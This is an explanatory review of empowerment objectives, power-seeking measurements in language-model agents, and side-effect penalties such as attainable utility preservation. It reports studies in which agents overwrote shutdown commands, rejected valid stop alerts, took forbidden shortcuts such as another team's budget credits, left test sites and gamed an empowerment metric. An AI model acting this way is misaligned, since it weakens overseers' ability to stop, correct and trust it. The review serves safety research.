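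The second experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Without an empowerment objective, they soon all moved the same way, and their average empowerment fell because each had little control over its own direction. When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

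In a variant with 100 agents, all but one maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and it moved against the rest of the flock. The followers aligned and gave up their freedom of direction. Increasing one agent's influence can therefore reduce that of the others, even when they are cooperating.

These simulations support the idea that agents' relative strength and how they are connected affect whether one dominates. But the simulations included no people, and they provide less evidence about deliberate exclusion because the agents couldn't lock each other out and didn't plan for each other's responses.

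### Short horizons, fading bonuses and goodwill

A short horizon removes some reasons for conflict, because the agent ignores interference after the horizon ends. But it doesn't solve the shutdown problem, because even if empowerment is measured over only one step, an agent that stays on gains it again at every later step.

An agent with a short horizon can also miss the benefits of helping. The dungeon companion initially protected the player only if it looked further ahead than the number of hits the player could survive, because otherwise it couldn't foresee the player's death. Guckelsberger and colleagues solved this by making an injured character's actions more likely to fail, so that any injury reduced empowerment immediately.

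Keeping the bonus small works only if the designer knows how small it has to be. In the shutdown example, that depends on the discount factor and on how much influence the agent has. A weight that is safe in testing may become unsafe after the agent acquires new tools.

The designer can also reduce the bonus over time. Hayashi and Takahashi suggest this so that empowerment encourages exploration early on and the task reward dominates later. Suppose $b$ starts at 0.2 and halves at every step, and the agent can still earn the task reward by shutting down later. Waiting is worthwhile only while $b$ is above 0.05, so the agent delays for two steps and is then willing to stop, instead of refusing permanently. Reducing the bonus doesn't undo anything the agent did while the bonus was high, such as disabling the switch, and it doesn't remove any instrumental reasons to avoid shutdown.

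People's goodwill gives the agent a reason for restraint as long as it needs their help. Suppose the person who flips the lamp also carries out requests, and would stop if the agent locked them out. If their help is worth 0.53 bits, as in the earlier example, the agent still gains by locking the door, because it recovers 0.81 bits of control over the lamp. If they reliably carry out any of four requests, their help is worth 2 bits and the agent does better to leave the door open. (Both figures assume that the lamp and the requests are independent, so the bits add up.)

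This protection depends on the agent's horizon being long enough to include the loss of people's help. It weakens if the agent can get the same results from a machine or can force people to keep helping. It also protects people only to the extent that they are useful, so someone who can get in the agent's way but can't help it has no protection.

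## Influence and power-seeking measured in language-model agents

The agents in the experiments described so far were small programs trained for a single game or simulation. A language-model agent is a general-purpose model, like the ones behind chatbots, connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. It reads a text description of its situation, writes a command, reads the result and repeats.

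Song and colleagues estimated, in bits, how much influence language-model agents have. Other researchers gave agents ordinary office and computer work and recorded how often the agents took more control than the work needed. The two approaches measure different things, because an agent can have a lot of influence without seeking it.

### Estimating influence from text

The simplest way to estimate influence is to count how often each action leads to each state. This fails with text, because a counting program treats two differently worded descriptions of the same position as two different states.

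Song and colleagues get around this with a method called EELMA, short for Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents. It estimates effective empowerment from records of what agents read and wrote:

1. Collect many runs. From each, take an observation $o$, the action $a$ that followed it, and an observation $o^+$ from a random number of steps later.
2. Convert each text into an embedding, a list of 32 numbers. A pretrained text model does most of this work, and further training helps it give similar numbers to different descriptions of the same state.
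3. Train a network to pick out the real later observation from a set of decoys when it sees only $o$. The network gives each candidate a score.
4. At the same time, train it to do the same test when it sees both $o$ and $a$.
5. Subtract the first score for the real later observation from the second, and average the difference over all the data.

As a formula, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathcal{E}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(o,a)^{\top}\psi(o^+) - \phi(o)^{\top}\psi(o^+)\right],$$

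where $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the networks that process the clues and the candidates. Each product approximates the logarithm of how much likelier the later observation is, given the clues, than it is on average. Suppose that knowing the current web page makes a certain later page 8 times likelier, and knowing both the page and the agent's click makes it 32 times likelier. The click accounts for a factor of 4, or 2 bits.

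EELMA takes its decoys from other runs. This would normally cause the error Belikov described, where a resemblance between present and future counts as influence. In EELMA, the error raises both scores equally, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

The errors in the two scores may not cancel. Training raises a lower bound on each score, but the difference between two lower bounds can be higher or lower than the true difference. Some of the estimates are negative, although true mutual information is never negative.

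### How accurate the estimates are

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA in two settings where they could calculate the true values. These were the grid with boxes described earlier and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the agent moves disks between three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means identical order.

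The researchers then had another language model reword the descriptions. EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits in the grid and 0.13 in the puzzle, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 for counting. The paper's appendix reports a less favourable result for reworded descriptions of the puzzle, where EELMA's estimate averaged 0.025 bits and the true value was 0.295. EELMA can therefore miss most of an agent's influence when the text describes a complicated state.

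Asking a language model to estimate empowerment worked much worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash received a definition of empowerment and data on the results of each action, but its estimates were 10 to 25 times too high.

### Influence and task performance

Song and colleagues propose effective empowerment as a stand-in for an agent's general ability. They adapt a theorem from the paper on AI assistants that introduced the term. Under the theorem, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain level of average reward if goals are spread evenly over all states, the agent can reach every state, and it tends to choose actions that serve its goal. People's requests aren't spread evenly over everything a computer can do, so the claim needs experimental support.

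In both games, changes that improved performance also raised the score. Agents that reasoned step by step before each move scored 0.19 bits in the grid, compared with 0.01 for agents that didn't. In the puzzle, the scores were 0.29 and 0.09.

A harder test used WebArena, which has working copies of websites where agents carry out realistic tasks. Song and colleagues compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all of which newer models now outperform. On a code-hosting site, a Reddit-style forum and a shop's administration pages, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. On the shop's customer pages there was no clear relationship. The researchers suggest that agents there could reach the right pages but failed at reasoning about prices.

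Across all sixteen combinations of model and site, the correlation between empowerment and reward is only 0.39. One reason is that sites differ in how much an agent can influence. GPT-4o earned almost the same reward on the shop's customer pages (0.066) as on its administration pages (0.069), but its empowerment was 0.69 bits on the customer pages and 0.46 bits on the administration pages. Empowerment is therefore more useful for comparing agents on one site than for comparing sites. It still correlated with reward more strongly than five simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, the best of which had a correlation of 0.16.

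The reward was also discounted, so slow successes counted for less. The o3 model completed more tasks than GPT-4o on three of the four sites but usually took more steps. It had lower discounted reward and lower empowerment on all four. A higher score on either measure therefore doesn't always mean that an agent completes more tasks.

### The login study

Song and colleagues also tested whether EELMA could detect when an agent gains access to more of a system. They changed the shop's administration site so that agents started logged out. To do its task, an agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them.

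GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. It failed in all 20 runs without that memory, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its runs. Averaged by run, valid entries scored 0.268 bits and invalid ones −0.094. The negative figure is an estimation error, but the difference between the two averages is statistically clear.

Most of the evidence comes from passwords, where valid entries scored 0.154 bits and invalid ones −0.112. Valid usernames also scored higher than invalid ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance because there were only 22 invalid usernames. A correct username gives an agent no access until it enters the right password.

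This suggests that a monitor could flag gains in control without a list of every action to look for. But the agent needed to log in to do its job, and the standard instructions for these tasks include the address of the page with the passwords. EELMA detected an increase in access, but that doesn't show that the agent took access it shouldn't have. In an appendix on power-seeking, Song and colleagues note that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean that an agent seeks power, and they propose the score only as a first screen for influential behaviour.

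Such a screen might miss an agent that seeks power reliably. An agent that enters the correct password every time it sees the login page scores 0, just like the agent that always walks through the door to the same place. GPT-4o's successes stood out partly because it often failed, entering 265 wrong passwords and 244 right ones. Including records of other agents that don't log in could help, because the login would then be harder to predict from the page alone.

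Song and colleagues note that the score also doesn't capture indirect influence on people's beliefs and decisions, so a low score wouldn't rule out manipulation.

### High scores without useful control

Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the forum tasks, but its empowerment score was about as high as those of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of 106 runs it left the test site for outside pages, most often the real Reddit. Song and colleagues call this jailbreaking, though they also describe it as the agent confusing the copy of Reddit with the real site. The agent did control which pages it saw, but those pages had nothing to do with its task.

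Another misleading result came from testing three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which agents use software tools. On airline tasks, where the models succeeded 28% to 34% of the time, larger models had higher empowerment (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits) and earned more reward. On retail tasks, where success rates were only 3% to 7%, the smaller models had higher measured empowerment. They invented many kinds of invalid request, which produced different error messages, and EELMA counted these messages as outcomes that the agent could control.

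For example, suppose an agent picks at random among eight invalid requests, and each produces a different error message that stays in the record. The agent's effective empowerment is 3 bits, while an agent that always makes the one correct request has 0 bits.

These failures would be more serious in a training reward than in an evaluation. Training would push an agent towards varied errors or outside websites if those earned the most bits. The correlation with task performance offers little protection, because Song and colleagues measured it in agents that were trying to complete tasks and had no incentive to raise their empowerment score. A trained agent might also find text that the embedding network misjudges, and earn reward without influencing anything.

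A designer could hide error messages from the estimator or count only pages on the assigned site. Each exclusion requires someone to decide which outcomes matter, and the measure was attractive mainly because it avoided that decision. Song and colleagues warn that optimising for empowerment can encourage agents to game the metric or explore unsafely. They recommend using the measure alongside measures of task success and explicit safety checks.

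### Agents that take more than a task needs

Most experiments on power-seeking don't estimate influence. They often measure a stand-in, such as whether a model evades human control or wins by illegitimate means (*Lessons from a Chimp*, 2025). In one experiment, researchers asked models to shut themselves down partway through a series of maths problems, and the models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command.

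In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for power-seeking in routine computer administration. They define it as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the assigned task requires. An agent can therefore take the extra permissions it needs to fix a server without counting as power-seeking, but not if it also gives itself lasting access.

The researchers tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on an isolated Linux machine. In each run, a model worked through ten tasks in one conversation. The four versions of the instructions varied in whether they threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, and whether they warned that people would review its work for shortcuts. The researchers ran each version ten times per model, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

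Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the records and flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%. Human reviewers confirmed 40 of them. After correction for the judge's errors, the rate was 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero for Grok 4 Fast, and between 0.28% and 1.54% for the other five models. The termination threat didn't raise the overall rate. The uncorrected rate was 1% with the threat alone and 2% with neither the threat nor the warning.

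Azarm and colleagues checked that the judge could recognise power-seeking by explicitly telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to gain privileges and to persist despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, which shows that it can recognise blatant cases but is little evidence that it can recognise subtle ones. The human reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had passed as harmless and assumed that the rest were too.

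Some of the behaviour the judge flagged may not have been power-seeking. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of upcoming tasks and often started on them without being asked, guessing what they involved. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of its high rate to this kind of hallucination. Grok 4 Fast had a clean record, but it tended to give up on hard tasks and completed at most 43% of them. Across all models, the rate of flagged behaviour was 8.7% for tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% for those that took five or fewer.

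Resistance to a change of goal was far more common, but Azarm and colleagues scored it separately. During some tasks they sent a security alert with the correct verification code, telling the model to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts as attempts to trick it, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs because it couldn't verify who had sent them. Suspicion of an unexpected message can be sensible security practice and doesn't require a wish for power. These refusals still matter for control, because people with the right code couldn't reliably stop the agent.

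### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

The low rates in *SysAdmin* don't explain why an agent takes extra control when it does. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) designed the tests in *Instrumental Choices* to separate some of the possible reasons. Earlier work had traced much of the apparent resistance to shutdown to ambiguous instructions, so they gave every task a clearly documented official route and a shortcut. They could vary how useful the shortcut was and whether it was permitted.

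Each of the seven tasks included a shortcut that could help the agent finish its work, though not every shortcut was a way of gaining power. In one task, the agent had to keep an online service within its budget and could take credits from another team without approval. In others, it could override maintenance rules or interfere with the controls that would shut a machine down. Software checked the final state of each system to see whether the agent had used the shortcut, instead of relying on the agent's own report.

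The researchers ran ten models three times on each of eight versions of seven tasks, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents used the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Three of the tasks produced 85% of the cases.

The rates varied widely between versions, each of which had 210 runs:

| Version of the task | Runs in which the agent used the shortcut |
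|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| Same, but with critical stakes | 1.9% |
| Policy on the shortcut vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points. The agents usually tried the official route before taking the shortcut. In the budget task, for example, GLM-5.1 took another team's credits when the approved measures left a shortfall, and wrote that the finance department could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished.

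The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is the most informative for distinguishing instrumental from intrinsic power-seeking. Agents had permission in both versions, but the rate was 7.6 points lower when the shortcut didn't help with the task. This is what you would expect if they used it to finish their work. An agent that valued extra resources or control for their own sake would often have had a reason to take them anyway.

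A small follow-up tested ways to reduce the behaviour in the two Gemini models when the official route was blocked. The models used the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs with no added measure. Three measures each cut this to 4 of 18: reminding the models of the policy, stating the specific rule in the instructions, and accepting a report of the obstacle as a finished task.

Of the 86 cases in the main results, 18 broke no rules, because they came from the two versions that permitted the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also caution that their tests record actions, not motives. The tasks were short and involved no real people or lasting consequences. Only 11 transcripts contained clear signs that a model suspected a test, but models could have had suspicions they didn't express.

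### Asking about power when there is no task

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for both kinds of power-seeking directly in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They scored 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring. They measured power-seeking, one of the five motives, with two tests.

The test of intrinsic preference has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about situations where the model has no obvious task. Its score is the share of answers that favour gaining power. The test of instrumental pursuit has 400 items in which the model plans how to complete a task while the researchers increase the pressure over several turns. Plans that accumulate resources or strengthen the model's position raise the score, and they raise it more if they appear early and with little prompting.

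Huang and colleagues then average the two scores and discuss their results only in terms of the average. A model that scores 0.6 for intrinsic preference and 0.2 for instrumental pursuit gets 0.4 overall, as does a model with those scores reversed. The first model would be more worrying when power serves no purpose, and the second when a task is hard to complete.

Combined scores for power-seeking were in the middle of the range for the five motives and varied considerably between models. Excessive agreement with users and bias in favour of AI were more pronounced. Extended reasoning raised the average motive score by 18% to 33% in the Qwen models that could run with or without it.

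Huang and colleagues multiply a model's scores for motives, capabilities and evasion to get an overall risk score. Across models, this score had a correlation of 0.84 with the failure rate in 400 simulated cases, where a model failed if it carried out a harmful action without the monitor catching it. The correlation supports the overall score as a predictor within those simulations, but it doesn't validate the questions about intrinsic preference on their own. Choosing a powerful option in a questionnaire is also weaker evidence of power-seeking than taking it when given the chance.

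### What the tests can show about an empowerment reward

None of these studies trained a model with an empowerment reward, so their low rates are weak evidence of how often such a model would seek power. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model to maximise its own influence, although a short literature search could miss one. Song and colleagues suggest using EELMA as a training objective in future work.

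The closest studies use empowerment in different ways. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to increase the user's influence instead of its own. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) rewards an agent for its own empowerment before fine-tuning it for specific tasks, but the agent is not a language model. *Learning to Choose* (2026) uses empowerment to guide a chain of AI agents in selecting methods of analysis. An action there scores well if it reliably produces consistent, interpretable results, which is a narrower aim than gaining control over a computer system or people.

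The existing tests could still help measure the effect of an empowerment bonus. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, add the bonus for one of them, and run both through *Instrumental Choices*. The version with a shortcut that is permitted but useless for the task would be especially informative, provided the shortcut still increased what the agent could do. The copy trained without the bonus should rarely take it, as in the original study. If the other copy took it often, that would be good evidence that the bonus had led it to value influence for its own sake.

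The same experiment could test whether current safeguards still work on an agent with an empowerment bonus. One safeguard, accepting a report of an obstacle, helped with the Gemini models, perhaps because it gave them another way to finish. An agent with the bonus would still have a reason to take the shortcut, since filing a report adds little to its influence.

Passing these tests wouldn't show that the bonus was harmless. The tests record broken rules, unneeded permissions and unapproved shortcuts, but an agent can also gain influence by acceptable means, such as keeping every permission it receives or becoming the only one that understands a system. Detecting that would require estimating the agent's influence over a much longer period than ten tasks in one conversation.

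## Penalising the agent's influence

An empowerment bonus gives an agent a reason to gather influence. The most direct remedy is to reverse the bonus's sign, so that the agent loses reward for having influence and receives $r_{\text{task}} - \beta\,\mathcal{E}_n(s)$ at each step. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggested this as a way to keep agents out of positions from which they could easily do damage. A cleaning robot, for example, shouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there.

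In the building with the locked door, the penalty works as the designer intends. A robot is penalised for 4 bits at every step while it holds the key and for 2 bits otherwise, so it gives up the key unless keeping it helps the task enough to outweigh the extra penalty. But the penalty is lowest when the robot is switched off, and Amodei and colleagues explain that the idea wouldn't work as written.

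### Why bits are a poor measure of impact

Suppose an agent can press a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses. It can press the button or leave it alone, so it has at most 1 bit of empowerment, the same as an agent that can turn a lamp on or off. The penalty is the same for both because empowerment doesn't measure how much an outcome matters.

The opposite error occurs if somebody writes down everything the agent does. Each sequence of actions then leaves a different set of notes, so the agent's empowerment is at its maximum even if nothing else in the world changes. On the open grid described earlier, the agent had 5.93 bits of empowerment over five steps. If its sensor also covers the notes, all 3,125 sequences produce different outcomes and it has 11.61 bits. A penalised agent would therefore gain by avoiding anyone who records its actions, which is bad for oversight.

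In the third counterexample, an agent can either break a vase or leave it intact. Having this option adds up to 1 bit to the agent's empowerment at every step, and so up to $\beta$ to its penalty. Breaking the vase now removes the option, which reduces the total discounted penalty by up to $10\beta$ if the discount factor is 0.9. The agent may therefore break a vase that has nothing to do with its task.

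A penalised agent can also lower its penalty by making the results of its actions less predictable. In the earlier lamp example, a person who flipped the lamp half the time reduced the agent's empowerment to 0 bits. A faulty switch would do the same, and a penalised agent would have no reason to repair it. Penalising effective empowerment instead doesn't help, because an agent that always cuts the power has an effective empowerment of 0.

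*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) suggests minimising only the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment. A simple version would penalise the agent only when its empowerment falls, so it would no longer gain by breaking the vase. But Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that an agent could offset the loss of one option by creating another. If it replaced a dish of sushi with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same, and it would not be penalised for the lost sushi. To catch this, a penalty has to track which outcomes the agent can still reach, not just how many.

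### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty of this kind, called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_N$, which can be random. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the discounted total reward the agent could collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and acted optimally afterwards. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

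$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

The size of this number depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, so the method divides it by a scale, which is the sum of the values $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ for doing nothing. If $P$ is the penalty and $S$ is the scale, the agent receives

$$r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\frac{P}{S},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is.

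Suppose a robot earns a task reward of 1 for crossing a room, and a box blocks the shortest path. The table uses invented values for three auxiliary goals and sets $\lambda$ to 0.67, the paper's default.

| Action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Penalty ÷ scale | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the box into a corner for good | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
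| Push the box aside | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Pick up a key | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.20 |

The robot pushes the box aside unless it would lose more than 0.27 by taking the longer path. None of the three goals has to be the designer's real goal. Turner and colleagues argue that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. For example, breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases. An agent that stays able to pursue random goals will therefore often stay able to pursue the right one.

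The robot receives a penalty of 0.20 for the key, although the key makes no goal harder to achieve, because AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. It penalises gains because a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, disabling the switch raises its ability to pursue almost every goal.

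The comparison also has to cover enough future steps. An agent that does nothing now may still have time to disable the switch at the next step, so comparing only single actions treats disabling it now as a small change. In Turner and colleagues' example, the penalty is 1 with a one-step comparison and $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at their discount factor of 0.996, if the comparison follows both choices until shutdown.

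They tested the method in five small grid worlds, each with one tempting side effect. The table lists which agents avoided it.

| Agent | Wedging a crate in a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off switch | Saving a vase, then putting it back in danger | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
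| AUP, penalising losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Full AUP was the only version to avoid all five. The auxiliary goals were random, and the researchers report that as few as five were enough. These worlds had only dozens of states, though, and the planning agents had perfect models of them.

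### Relative reachability and the choice of baseline

Relative reachability, the method in the last row, came slightly earlier. Krakovna and colleagues designed it because simpler penalties asked only whether the agent could still get back to some earlier state. Any irreversible action then earned the maximum penalty, so an agent that had broken one vase had no reason to spare a hundred more. Their measure instead averages the loss over all states:

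$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s}\max\left(\rho(s'_t,s) - \rho(s_t,s),\,0\right).$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ is the baseline state used for comparison, and $\rho(x,y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. Suppose the building has sixteen places, which we treat as its only states, and travelling time doesn't matter. An agent that loses the key can no longer reach twelve of them, so its penalty is $12/16 = 0.75$. An agent that gains the key gets no penalty, so this version is a weak defence against power-seeking.

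Both methods depend on the baseline. Comparing with the starting state gives the agent a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent takes the dish off the belt because it couldn't bring the sushi back once the person had eaten it.

Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted avoids this but causes another problem. In a second environment, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so keeping it intact counts as a deviation and adds to the penalty at every step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

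The "stepwise" baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalised for each change only once. It fails when doing nothing is harmful. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so an agent at the wheel would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the comparison is with a crash. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes choosing a baseline and a way to measure change as "more of an art than a science".

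### What happened in larger environments

Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, so Krakovna and colleagues consider it impractical beyond grid worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. Its side effects are the disturbances it causes to green patterns that do not affect its reward.

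Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted AUP to this game, which has billions of states. They trained a network to compress what the agent sees into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. The table compares this method with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
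| Build patterns, with few green cells | Higher | 28% as many |
| Remove cells | About equal | About 75% as many |
| Build patterns, with more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% as many |

A cruder penalty on every changed cell prevented more side effects in two of the four tasks, but the agent earned less reward, and in the last task it usually earned none.

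These are the best results for AUP in a large environment, but they are only partly understood. One auxiliary reward worked better than four or eight, the opposite of the pattern in the small worlds, and Turner lists this as an unanswered question. The game also scores damage to patterns and contains no people or off switch, so it doesn't test whether the penalty limits the agent's power.

### Whether the penalty limits power

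Turner proves that, roughly speaking, the AUP penalty for an action is at least as large as the expected change in the agent's POWER compared with doing nothing. The bound applies to both gains and losses, and it explains why AUP agents accept shutdown. An agent can still gain power if its task reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

The thesis also asks what the best behaviour would be for an agent that will learn its real goal later. If the agent has a chance $p$ of learning the goal at each step, it should act until then as if its reward were

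$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_R[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}_R[V^*_R(s,\gamma)].$$

The second term is the average value the agent could obtain once it knows its goal, which is closely related to its POWER. The ideal agent in this model therefore earns reward for its own power. Turner warns that this may be a bad idea in a world shared with people, because the agent might stop them from correcting it or move beyond their reach. The model excludes this risk by assuming that people can always tell the agent its real goal.

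The same model gives the penalty weight as $\lambda = p/(1-p)$. Turner writes that $\lambda$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so an agent should be more cautious if correction will come later. But in this formula $\lambda$ falls toward 0 as $p$ does, from 1 when $p$ is 0.5 to about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01.

In a test of the idea, the agents switched to a new, randomly chosen goal after ten steps. The AUP agent did better than an agent with no penalty on 780 of 1,000 goals in the crate world, but on only 493 of 1,000 in the world with the person. Avoiding a collision with someone matters a great deal to people but has little effect on an agent's ability to pursue random goals. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the related point that AUP protects the agent's own options, not those of the people affected.

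### Agents that want to be switched off

An empowerment penalty can make an agent prefer to be off, because its empowerment is lowest then. Conitzer proposes giving an AI this preference deliberately, building on work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter and by Goldstein and Robinson. The AI's main goal would be to get itself shut down, with helping people as a secondary goal.

The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, with a shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability would let the AI out. For example, designers worried about unrestricted internet access could create a web page that opens the inner sandbox when the AI visits it. An AI too weak to escape would work on its secondary goal, while one strong enough to be dangerous would reach the button and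 shut itself down.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that this would prevent people from ever building a dangerous AI, under four assumptions. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level such that:

- an AI at that level can escape the inner sandbox;
- people test an AI between the two levels before building anything stronger;
- that AI escapes and presses the button immediately;
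- people then stop building stronger AI.

Each could fail. Designers might overlook a dangerous ability, or progress might jump past the safe range. After a shutdown, a company might strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. The AI might also pursue shutdown in a harmful way, such as by creating other AI systems to keep it off. If it learned in training to complete every goal it receives, it might delay shutdown until it finishes its secondary task. Conitzer also worries that people could come to depend on an AI that eventually escapes.

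*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers another way training can undermine the goal. If the agent comes to value steps towards shutdown for their own sake, it may stay on indefinitely to keep taking them. An empowerment bonus would also work against the main goal, because pressing the button ends all the agent's influence.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that an agent that could easily switch itself off would be fairly safe but not very useful. The inner sandbox is meant to solve this problem by making escape too hard for a harmless AI. Conitzer expects a well-designed AI to give up after a short attempt and get on with its work, but reports no experiments.

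### The cost in usefulness

Penalties on influence reduce the net reward for much useful work, because that work requires influence. In the table of invented numbers above, the robot loses 0.20 for picking up the key, whether it needs the key for a delivery or is only collecting keys. A large enough reward for the delivery outweighs this penalty, but a designer who raises $\lambda$ to prevent larger gains in power also discourages more deliveries.

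If the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, is high enough, the agent does nothing. In the small worlds with a goal square, reaching it ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty then equalled the scale, leaving the agent with a reward of $1-\lambda$, so it never reached the goal if $\lambda$ was above 1. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving when the researchers raised the weight far enough. For the small worlds, where a mistake does little harm, Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does its job.

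*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) tested a penalty with the same form on language models. It replaced the auxiliary $Q$-values with scores from weaker models acting as overseers. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious alternative. The weight $\lambda$ rises after each violation and falls after each step without one, which steers the violation rate towards a chosen target.

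One experiment ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a text adventure game from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, with five copies of a smaller model checking for harm, dishonesty and similar problems. It counted only violations that the agent could have avoided.

| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
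| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target removed about two fifths of the violations with no measurable loss of reward, while the strictest reduced the reward by about a quarter. In a second test, on software repairs, even loose targets reduced performance a lot. The overseers judged ethics rather than influence, so the results support the form of the penalty more than its use against power-seeking. Overman and Bayati add that controlling an average rate is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, and a successful attempt to take control could be one of those.

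No one seems to have published a test of AUP itself, or of an empowerment penalty, on a current language model. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) varied the penalties for bad outcomes from zero to twenty times their normal size. Stronger penalties narrowed or slowed the search for loopholes but didn't change what the models were optimising.

Developers can limit an agent's influence with external controls. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one system that gives each use of a tool only the permissions it needs and another that blocks hard-to-reverse actions. These limits don't depend on changing the agent's objective, but they work only if the agent can't get around them. Instructions alone are weaker. *SurvAIval* (2026), which measured self-preservation in 15 models, reports that clearer instructions reduce self-preservation only partly,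 if at all.

Whether a penalty is worth the lost usefulness depends partly on how likely agents are to resist control without one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) calls this loss a "safety tax" and argues that researchers need a clearer account of what causes resistance to shutdown, and how much there is, before deciding whether to accept the loss.

### Limiting the bonus instead

A designer might want to keep some of the bonus because it helps an agent explore. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that an agent drawn to places where it has more control is more likely to discover valuable strategies there. Two simple limits would be to cap the bonus or shorten its horizon. The room and key examples suggest what each would do, but nobody appears to have tested whether either keeps this benefit while removing the risk.

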